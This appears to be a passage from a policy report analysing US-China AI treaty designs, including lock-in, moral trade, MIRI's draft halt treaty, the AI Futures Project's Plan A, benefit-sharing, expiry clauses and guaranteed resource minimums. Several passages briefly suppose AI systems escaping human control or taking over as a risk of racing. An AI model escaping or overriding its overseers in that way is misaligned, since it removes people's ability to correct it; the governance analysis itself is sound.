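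Even when value is linear, trade can make sharing better than giving the leader everything, if the same resources can serve both sides at once. Forethought imagines one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom, and suggests that they could create a society whose members have both. If a joint project achieved 80% of what each side wanted, it would score 0.80 whichever side was right, compared with 0.60 for giving the leader everything. But Forethought thinks such overlaps are unlikely between linear views, because each would want every resource used in its own very particular way. Having similar views does not necessarily help, since two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer environmentalists.

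Moral trade also requires that someone with the right values takes part. If one person in 1,000 has those values, a ruling group of ten people chosen at random has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 almost certainly includes several. Through trade, even a small minority could obtain much of what it values, provided it starts with some power.

Ord points out that such trades require each side to trust that the other is doing what it promised, and that it would not have done so anyway. Inspectors can help only with the first. A government could announce a weapons programme it never meant to carry out so that its rival would pay it to stop. Ord expects people to stop offering trades where such incentives do more harm than good. That is less reassuring between two armed states, because the one that refuses to pay may have to face the weapon.

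The gains are also hard to add up because different moral theories have no common unit of value. The table avoids this problem only by scoring each side's ideal future as 1.

### How mistakes come to light

The second argument is that later generations often could not correct a treaty's moral mistakes, which makes moral uncertainty about its terms matter more. Its premises are that any terms signed now will probably contain serious moral mistakes, that societies discover such mistakes partly through rivalry, emigration and open debate, and that lasting dominance by one power weakens all three.

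In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls an outcome path-dependent if it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. His example is the American founders, who wrote liberal values into a constitution that has helped sustain them for over 250 years. If the United States now gains the most influence over advanced AI, those values could shape the very long run. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

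A short treaty could have very long effects if it gave the leading power time to make itself much harder to challenge. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Five such stages, each twice as long as the last, would cover 310 years. If each had a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeeded would be 59%.

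Rivals help expose mistakes by showing what a different policy achieves. About three million people left East Germany for the West before its government closed the border in Berlin in 1961. They could compare the two systems, and leave, because another German state existed next door. Debate also helps expose mistakes, but Forethought points out that a world dictator would never have to answer opposing arguments or even hear them. Values also change somewhat with each new generation, but rulers who could choose the preferences of AI systems, and perhaps of children, might end that change too.

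However, a society that can correct its mistakes can also abandon good rules. Suppose a rule has a 70% chance of being right when governments adopt it. If they lock it in, the chance stays at 70%. If they leave it open, say that each year they have a 2% chance of correcting the rule if it is wrong and a 0.5% chance of abandoning it if it is right. In the long run, the rule in force will be right 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 80% of the time, so leaving it open is better. But if the yearly chance of abandoning a right rule is 1%, the figure is 67%, and locking the rule in is slightly better. The argument is therefore much stronger against locking in answers to disputed questions, such as who should have more power, than against locking in a rule that is almost certainly right, such as a ban on engineered plagues.

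We cannot tell from history which rates are realistic. Attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have improved by modern standards, but Forethought notes that modern people would tend to approve of whatever values history had given them. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. If this is a moral catastrophe, rivalry between states has done little to correct it, because the animals cannot protest or move to another country. Dominant powers have corrected some wrongs. Many countries gave up the slave trade under pressure from Britain, and they might have kept it longer if Britain's navy had not been so much stronger than the others.

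### Terms chosen without knowing who will win

The third argument is that the leader's terms are likely to be unfair because of how it gets them. The premise is that terms are fair if people would accept them without knowing which side they would be on. But a leader near its peak knows which side it is on, and what it can demand depends on what would happen if the talks failed.

The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of test in 1955, and the philosopher John Rawls used a version of it in 1971, which he called the *veil of ignorance*. Harsanyi thought people behind the veil would maximise their expected utility, and so would pick the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utilities, whereas Rawls thought they would pick the arrangement whose worst position is least bad.

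In Forethought's model, a leader with a 90% chance of winning the race gets about 8,850 units under Nash bargaining, and the weaker side gets 1,150. Under Harsanyi's test, someone with logarithmic utility and an equal chance of being on either side would value this treaty as much as a guaranteed 3,190 units. They would prefer an even split, which guarantees 5,000. Rawls's test also favours an even split, because the worse-off side would get 5,000 rather than 1,150.

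The tests can also give different results. Suppose letting the leader move faster would create more wealth, so an unequal treaty gave it 16,000 units and the weaker side 4,000. Harsanyi's chooser would value this as much as a guaranteed 8,000 and accept it. Rawls's chooser would refuse, because 4,000 is less than 5,000. Impartiality alone does not rule out unequal terms, but it requires a better reason for them than the leader's strength.

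Forethought argues that early deals resemble a choice behind a veil of ignorance, while late ones reflect each side's power. When both sides are equally likely to win, each government has to consider how it would live with the losing side's terms. That pressure fades as the likely winner becomes clearer, and under Nash bargaining the leader's share rises almost in step with its chance of winning. On this view, waiting to make a deal until one side's lead is near its peak is close to the worst timing for fairness.

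But an early deal may be fairer between the two powers without being fairer to anyone else. Their ignorance is only partial, as Forethought acknowledges. In 2026 both governments know which country they run and which has more advanced chips. Neither has to consider what terms it would want if it were Brazil, which already knows that it won't win. A person behind a complete veil of ignorance would have about a 4% chance of being American, a 17% chance of being Chinese and a 79% chance of being neither, and so would care most about countries outside the talks.

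Early deals also have a drawback, because people who don't know who will win usually don't understand the stakes well either. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. The equal starting shares did not prevent these bad bargains, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A government that signed away future resources in 2026 could make the same kind of mistake.

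A defender of the leader's terms might also say that its lead is not just luck, because its companies took risks and its scientists worked hard. But an entrenching treaty lets the leader decide what others may build, and that effort is a much weaker reason for this than for letting the leader keep what it built.

### Power that others cannot check

The fourth argument concerns the leader's power over other countries, even if the leader never uses it. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) defines freedom as *non-domination*. People are free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has the power to interfere in it without their permission or control. Even if a benevolent despot leaves people alone, they are not free, because they depend on the despot's goodwill.

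Pettit applies this to relations between countries. His test is whether their representatives can talk straight to one another, without any having to adopt the "mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". He objects to dominating a state only because citizens who control their own government lose some of that control if a foreign power can overrule it.

The argument then needs a second premise, that entrenched terms give the leader this kind of power, and only some terms would. Suppose two treaties each leave China with 100,000 advanced chips. Under the first, both countries accept limits and a joint panel settles disputes. Under the second, Washington decides each year how many chips China may have, and it always chooses 100,000. China depends on Washington's goodwill only under the second. Pettit similarly distinguishes between limits that a state endorses by joining a treaty and limits that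 others impose on it. That distinction is less clear if the state had no tolerable alternative to signing, and a signature is weak evidence that people born 50 years later consent.

A rule can also be strict without being a form of domination. On Pettit's account, a free people has no right to harm other peoples or to exploit shared resources one-sidedly, just as a free person has no right to injure others. Tough limits on dangerous AI could therefore be compatible with everyone's freedom if they applied to the leading power too and it could not change them alone.

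The hardest reply to answer concerns China's political system. A defender of American terms could say that if Chinese citizens do not control their government, restraining it takes no control away from them. Pettit himself gives full protection only to states that represent their people. He thinks it would be "madness" to make the independence of an oppressive state an ideal, because doing so could protect mass murder.

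Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, disagrees. People under a dictatorship still have the basic power to create a new political order together, and a foreign country that dominates their state also dominates them in that respect. The foreign country cannot justify this by pointing to benefits for individuals, because domination is a continuing relationship rather than a single act. People whom outsiders protect from their own government would still depend on the outsiders' goodwill. Gädeke does not think other countries should ignore oppression. But if the argument is right, China's lack of democracy does not by itself entitle another country to hold permanent power over it.

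### Countries that sign nothing

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. But in practice, two powers that controlled the supply of advanced chips could agree to sell them only to countries that accepted limits on AI. India or Brazil could refuse only by going without the chips. As in Gruber's account of institutions, they would be choosing from options that others had already made worse.

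Forethought's general case for early deals is that they improve both parties' prospects and hurt nobody else. That is plausible for two people who insure each other, but not for two governments that divide all future resources between them. Ord accepts that moral trades can make things worse by the standards of people outside them. He thinks the harm is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views take part, but a treaty between the United States and China would leave most of the world's moral views unrepresented.

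A treaty could also deprive smaller countries of the choice between two powers. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and Egypt later got the money from the Soviet Union. If the two powers had agreed to act together, Egypt would have had no other power to turn to. Monteiro's point about small states in a world with one great power would then apply to a world with two.

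Yet rivalry has often been terrible for smaller countries, as it was in Korea, Vietnam and Angola, and a nuclear war or an uncontrollable AI would harm them too. Suppose a treaty cut the risk of a global catastrophe from 10% to 4% but cost each outside country 3% of its future income. Its expected income would rise from 90% of what it would be with no risk and no treaty to 0.96 × 0.97 = 93%. An outside country could reasonably welcome such a treaty. But it would still gain if the two powers took 6% of its income, so this benefit does not show that the terms are fair.

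### The dangers of a divided world

If several parties keep power, they can threaten one another. Forethought considers this a serious problem for moral trade. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless a person who does care hands over resources. If the threat succeeds, the person who cares has fewer resources for doing good. If it fails and the other side carries it out, the harm could be enormous. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose power to those who do.

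In the earlier example with square-root returns, a 60/40 split scored 0.72 and giving the leader everything scored 0.60. If every 1% of resources used to carry out threats reduced the score by 0.10, using about 1.2% this way would cancel the split's advantage. If a war would destroy everything of value, the split would also be worse than giving the leader everything once the total risk of war exceeded about 16%. A yearly risk of just 0.1% would add up to 18% over 200 years.

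These comparisons favor the leader because they assume that giving it everything would not lead to cruelty or war. Forethought argues that the people most likely to become world dictators are also more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and nobody outside the regime could intervene. The risk would be lower if the leader had working elections and courts.

A world with several powers can also lack most of the benefits of diversity. Two dictatorships could divide the world, censor the same ideas and return each other's refugees. Their subjects could not leave and would have little chance to learn that anyone lived differently. If new technology made defence much easier than attack, this could last a very long time, because neither power could conquer the other. Moral uncertainty and the need to correct mistakes would both be reasons to prefer an open society with most of the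 world's power to this arrangement, even though the open society would dominate everyone else.

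## Treaty designs that keep, share or phase out the advantage

Proposals for an AI treaty range from a worldwide halt to a joint US-Chinese project, and they differ most in how they affect the leader's advantage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, has drafted a treaty to stop its development. *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", a slowdown in which rivals approach the frontier. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would trade access to AI for cooperation. Forethought considers a fixed division of future resources and cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib for the major powers to develop frontier AI together.

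| Design | What happens to the leader's margin | What the weaker side gets | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt for all | Mostly frozen in models, but could shrink in chips | Safety from a rival's breakthrough | No fixed end, and a state that leaves must give up its large chip clusters |
| Slowdown with open research | Shrinks towards parity | Published algorithms and time to catch up | If the deal fails, each side destroys the other's new data centres |
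| Leader-run coalition | Lasts while the leader controls access | Money, models or chips | The leader can cut off some of the benefits |
| Fixed division of resources | Becomes a guaranteed share | A smaller guaranteed share | Never, unless the parties set a term |
| Joint development | Disappears in whatever they build together | Equal knowledge of the best systems | Either side can leave with what it has learned |

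### A halt for everyone

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from a new international agency. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into sites that the agency monitors. The agency could also ban research into better algorithms and chips.

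These limits are the same for everyone, but they would preserve part of the American lead. The draft does not make the leader delete its existing models or hand them over, and a rival could not train anything as large. The lead in chips is less secure, because the agency would normally approve chip sales between members. It would be more cautious about chipmaking equipment, first assessing the risk that the buyer might leave the treaty. However much of its lead remained, the leader could no longer use it to build a system that dominates everyone else, which is what the weaker side has most reason to fear.

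The numerical limits would be easy to change, unlike the main text. A 15-member council could adjust the limits by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on it, but none could veto a change to the limits. A change to the main text would fail if any member voted against it. The members would review the treaty every three years.

A state could withdraw on the same grounds as from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable all its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Even after it left, other members could sabotage or bomb its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A small country would gain nothing by leaving. But if the United States left and kept its chips, the other members would have to attack a nuclear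 power or let it keep them.

### A slowdown that lets others catch up

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, released in July 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* puts its arrival at 2030 without the plan. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises the four principles that Kokotajlo set out in an interview. The United States and China would prohibit rapid, AI-driven jumps in AI research. Developers would publish how they train their most advanced models. Companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability. If the deal broke down, each side would lose the data centres it had built since signing.

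Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains how the two powers would stay level. They would locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to sites that both could inspect. Both countries would be subject to the same ceiling on AI capability, which they would raise together. Other governments would follow the rules in return for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, but would have little say. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's view that China could plausibly agree, partly because China is behind and "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

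Under a tie, the United States would lose most of its lead. Its advantage in algorithms would disappear as companies published their research. Its share of the world's computing power would fall from about 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that open algorithms and time to catch up would make the deal attractive in Beijing but are also the terms most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. Inspections cannot resolve this dilemma, because they can show whether a country is keeping its promises but don't give it a reason to make them.

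In Forethought's bargaining model, the dilemma is real when no division satisfies both sides. With the milder, square-root preferences, a leader that thinks it has a 90% chance of winning demands at least 81% of the total. A weaker side that thinks its own chance is 50% demands at least 25%, so the two demands add up to at least 106%.

If both governments also believe that a race carries a 25% risk of a catastrophe that leaves each with nothing, the leader's minimum acceptable share falls to 46% and the weaker side's to 14%, so both would accept an even split. The leader accepts an even split whenever it puts the risk of catastrophe from racing above about 22%. But a treaty can also fail to prevent a catastrophe. Kokotajlo puts the risk at roughly 15% even under Plan A. With that risk included, the leader accepts an even split only if it puts the risk from racing above 33%.

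Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues. A government that agreed with him would mostly escape the dilemma, but one that put the risk at 10% would still face it. Parity is therefore a realistic goal only if Washington becomes much more afraid of AI than it has seemed in 2026. The team behind Plan A isn't counting on that. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Friedman reports individual estimates of 3–15%.

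The plan also leaves much of the bargaining for later. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites a scene in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators disagree. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. The critic objects that international agreements are supposed to replace such contests with a procedure, and suspects that any procedure acceptable to one power would be unacceptable to the other. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better structure, and that openness plus case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation. But if the governments settle disputes by bargaining power, each has a strong reason to keep its share of that power.

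### What happens if the slowdown fails

Plan A lets computing power keep growing but restrains improvements in software. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to a city putting up flammable buildings while it holds back a fire. Total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make a runaway acceleration in AI research about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the acceleration would be 25 times faster than without a deal. If it broke down in 2040, the acceleration would be about 600 times faster, and a change that would have taken a year could take a day.

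A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts these figures because some experiments take a week no matter how many chips a company has. That makes the single-day figure implausible, but even a tenfold acceleration would leave governments far less time to react.

The plan would make the new computing power easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted permission from the rival. If either country cheated, the other could shut down or destroy the cheater's data centres. Each would then fall back on a reserve of chips in "cold storage", with the two reserves sized to match the balance before the deal.

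This reserve is meant to reassure Washington that it will not lose its lead for good, but Forethought points out that it also gives Beijing less reason to carry out the threat. If the United States cheated in 2040 and China did nothing, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States, compared with a tenth as much if it destroyed the American data centres and lost its own in return. To stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A Chinese government might well decide to race instead, and if Washington expects that, the threat does not deter it.

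The reserve would not fully restore the American lead either. China would keep everything it had learned from published research, and probably the latest chip technology. Forethought fears that China could then win the race, and thinks a Chinese win would probably produce a single global dictator. It still thinks Plan A would reduce the danger of losing control of AI much more than it would raise the danger of Chinese dominance, but it asks for variants that do more to maintain the present balance.

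*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, defends the siting of the data centres. If the American ones were far from China, the two countries might fight over them, or might not bother to destroy them. In Mongolia the Americans could not hold their data centres, so they would wreck them as they left, without anyone needing to bomb them. The paper also suggests adding safer models to the reserve, along with large numbers of chips that can run only those models, so that both countries would keep something valuable after a breakdown. Carrying out the threat would then mean losing less, but the ratio that would put China off would not change.

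*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Tom Davidson's criticism of the plan constructive. Davidson raised the dry-tinder problem, and Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, treats the threat of mutual destruction as the plan's answer to it. That answer works only if every government, including those that take office long after the signing, fears runaway AI enough to wreck much of its own economy to stop it.

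Forethought leans towards the reverse approach, at least at first. Governments would ban new chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. They could allow more chips later, whereas persuading anyone to destroy valuable data centres would be very hard. However, software is more likely to leak to secret projects, and Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall. A freeze on chips would keep the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one, which would make the freeze easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

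In an online discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project described a longer halt, lasting decades, as a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. But *Five counterintuitive insights* reports an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of failing or seriously decaying within ten years. At that rate, a 25-year halt would have about an 18% chance of surviving.

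### Access in exchange for restraint

A leader that wants to keep its margin can use *strategic benefit-sharing* to persuade others to accept it. It offers money, access to AI models or computing hardware to countries that support its policies or limit what they build. Amodei's coalition would work roughly like this.

How long the leader's margin lasts depends on what it offers. If it offers access to a model that runs in its own data centres, it gives up little of its lead, because it can cut off that access within minutes. Hardware is much harder to take back. In the 1950s Canada agreed to build a research reactor in India, and the United States sold India heavy water for it. Both deals limited India to peaceful uses, but India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

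A government that gives up its own AI industry in return for foreign models depends on the supplier to keep providing them, whereas one that receives chips can keep using them if relations break down. Beijing would therefore want the benefits that most reduce the American lead, while Washington would rather give those it can take back.

Promises of access also depend on who governs the leading country. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a regulation that sorted countries into groups for chip exports. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps that they could raise by accepting security conditions, and China stayed largely shut out. The Trump administration cancelled the regulation in May, before its main requirements took effect. A treaty would be harder to cancel, but a country that gave up its own chip industry in return for access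 would still take a large risk.

Friedman recommends starting small, for example by conditionally relaxing export controls in exchange for limited inspections. If either government broke its promise, the other could reverse its concession. Small exchanges would not settle who leads in the long run, but they would let each side find out whether the other keeps its word before either had given up much.

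### Dividing the results or building together

Forethought's fixed division would set each side's share of the resources AI later makes available, such as energy from space, while nobody knows who will win. A leader could keep better models and more chips and still promise its rival 30% of those resources. This turns a lead that might disappear into a share meant to last, which makes it the most direct form of lock-in among the five designs. In return, the weaker side gets protection from ruin.

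Under Goldstein and Salib's proposal for joint development, as Forethought describes it, the rivals would build the decisive technology together, which would reduce their motive to race. As long as neither ran a secret laboratory, neither would have to guess at the other's progress. But the leader would share its knowledge at the start, and the weaker side could then leave the project and keep what it had learned. If both then had the same models, the country with more chips and factories would pull ahead. That favours the United States while it has far more chips, but might favour China later, given its strength in manufacturing.

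Europe offers an encouraging precedent. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed to put their coal and steel industries, which supplied the materials of war, under a common authority. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, hoped this would make war between France and Germany materially impossible, and the two have not fought since. But West Germany was a defeated country under partial occupation, and the United States protected all six members from the Soviet Union. No outside power could protect the United States and China in the same way.

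### Expiry, review and the race before renewal

Any of these designs could be temporary. A treaty can expire on a fixed date, or continue indefinitely but let its members review it.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that governments choose limited terms because they often cannot tell in advance how an agreement will divide the gains, and they fear being stuck with a bad bargain. A limited term lets them see how the agreement works and then renegotiate. In a random sample of treaties, she found that states were more likely to limit the duration when they faced this uncertainty. One of her examples is the Non-Proliferation Treaty's original 25-year term.

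Renegotiation has costs too, so the best term is a compromise. Suppose each round of talks costs K, and that every year since the last round adds V to the yearly cost of outdated terms. If the parties renegotiate every N years, the average yearly cost is

K/N + V × N/2,

which is lowest when N = √(2K/V). With K = 50 and V = 1, the best term is ten years. If AI makes terms go out of date four times as fast, it falls to five years. But if every renewal sets off an arms race that makes the talks four times as costly, it rises to 20.

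The main difficulty with expiry dates is that they can set off a race for the stronger position. Forethought warns that if one side is stronger when the treaty expires, the new terms will reflect its strength, and the parties will lose much of the protection a longer deal would have given them. Both sides know this in advance, so they may race as the date approaches, and the original deal may unravel.

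A treaty with a fixed end date can break down long before that date. Suppose two countries keep a ten-year treaty only because cheating would end their later cooperation. In the tenth year there is no later cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Both foresee this in the ninth year, so they cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments seldom reason so strictly, and some would comply out of habit or concern for their reputation. But the last years of a treaty that held back a decisive technology would still be dangerous.

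Negotiators could reduce the danger by extending the treaty long before it expires. A 20-year treaty might require talks every five years, with each successful round restoring the full 20 years. If a round failed, the two sides would still have 15 years to try again. Negotiators could also agree that the old terms continue until both sides accept new ones. This removes the deadline, but it lets whichever side the old terms favour veto any change, so a temporary treaty could become permanent.

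The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has a review clause instead of an expiry date. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and others refused to recognise the claims. The treaty left the claims as they were and banned military activity. It came into force in 1961, and after 30 years any member with voting rights could call a conference to review it. If the members then failed to bring an amendment into force within two years, any of them could give notice to leave. Forethought attributes the review clause partly to uncertainty about how valuable Antarctic resources would be, and thinks it may have made the treaty possible.

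The 30 years passed in 1991, and no member has called the conference. Instead, the members signed a protocol that year that banned mining, and they made the ban very hard to change before 2048. Governments had competed for position to some extent beforehand. The number of voting members rose from 12 to 26 by 1990, while governments were negotiating over minerals, and a new member normally had to do substantial research in Antarctica to get a vote. But they were competing to build research stations, which could not give anyone control of the world, and mining in Antarctica was too expensive to be worth a serious quarrel. The stakes of a review would be much higher under an AI treaty with the same clause.

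The European coal and steel treaty expired in 2002, at the end of its fixed 50-year term. By then its members had integrated in so many other ways that the expiry gave none of them an advantage. Expiry is therefore safest when the treaty has already removed the rivalry that made it necessary. A ten-year AI treaty that merely postponed the race would expire in much worse conditions, especially if computing power had kept growing.

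### Voiding, caps and guaranteed minimums

Governments could also protect themselves from a bad bargain without setting an end date. Forethought suggests several safeguards. Most are for deals between individuals, but some could work between states.

One option is to cancel a deal if a party seriously misjudged it, given what anyone could have known at the time. Existing treaty law offers little help, since Article 48 of the Vienna Convention lets a state escape a treaty because of an error about a fact essential to its consent, but not because of poor judgement. Forethought suggests that the parties could name a future AI model in advance and let it decide whether their deal was ill-conceived. The model would have to distinguish a real mistake from a fair gamble that one side lost and now regrets. Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on whose model to use. A government that expected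 to win such a ruling could treat the treaty as temporary from the start.

A simpler safeguard is to cap how much anyone can commit. Forethought gives the example of limiting individuals to 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. The same cap on its two great powers would let them divide only 1,000 of the 10,000 units in advance. If the terms turned out to be foolish, the other 9,000 would still be undivided.

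Even a commitment this small could give the weaker side most of the protection it needs. Suppose each power is guaranteed 500 units and the winner of the race takes the rest. The table uses Forethought's logarithmic preferences and a leader with a 90% chance of winning. For each arrangement, it shows how many units, received with certainty, each side would consider equally good.

| Arrangement | Leader | Weaker side |
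|---|---|---|
| Race with no agreement | 3,981 | 2.5 |
| Race with 500 units guaranteed to each | 7,080 | 670 |
| Even split | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Both sides gain a great deal from a guaranteed minimum share. The leader prefers it to an equal split, so Washington might accept it when it would not accept parity. The guarantee also leaves most of the future undecided, which limits the damage if the negotiators are wrong about what matters.

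A guaranteed minimum could also make expiry dates less dangerous. Suppose two equal powers are about to renegotiate, and whichever wins a last-minute race will get 88.5% under the new terms. If the treaty permanently guarantees each side 30%, the winner can get at most 70%. On the logarithmic scale, this shrinks the gap between winning and losing by about 58%.

But a minimum share does not stop a race, so it does nothing about the risk that the winner loses control of its AI. The loser also needs some way to enforce the promise once the winner is much stronger. The winner gives up less by keeping a promise of 5% than one of 50%, so the smaller promise is more believable, but a winner that wanted everything could still break it.

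### When there is far more to share

How much a leader would mind keeping such promises depends on how rich it expects to be. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that advanced AI could increase total wealth so much that rivals would do better to secure large gains for everyone than to fight over shares. He calls this aim *Paretotopian*, after "Pareto improvement", the economic term for a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

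Suppose two powers hold 10 units of wealth each and value wealth logarithmically. If total wealth doubles to 40 units, an even split gives the leader 20 units and a 90% share gives it 36. The leader's utility gain from the even split is 54% of its gain from the larger share. If total wealth instead grows to 10,000 units, that figure rises to 91%, because an even split already makes the leader 500 times richer and taking most of the rival's half adds little utility.

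Growth also gives the leader less reason to gamble on a larger share. Suppose it could try for 90% instead of accepting half, but would fall to 1 unit if the attempt failed. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 16% when wealth doubles, but only below about 6% when wealth grows 500-fold, because the leader has more to lose. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar claim for Plan A, that AI would create "a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone".

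The argument weakens if governments care about their position relative to a rival. A leader with 90% of the resources has nine times as much as its rival whether the total is 40 units or 10,000, so growth doesn't make an even split more attractive to a government that cares only about the ratio. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, China would be about 1,000 times richer, but the ratio of the American economy to China's would have grown ninefold, and the United States could easily crush China.

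Governments have good reason to care about such ratios as long as wealth can buy weapons. A treaty that relied on Drexler's argument would therefore have to share wealth generously and limit military power separately. Plan A tries to do this by confining AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor, and by capping growth at one doubling a year. Wealth and military power are hard to separate in practice, because the same data centre can design both medicines and weapons.
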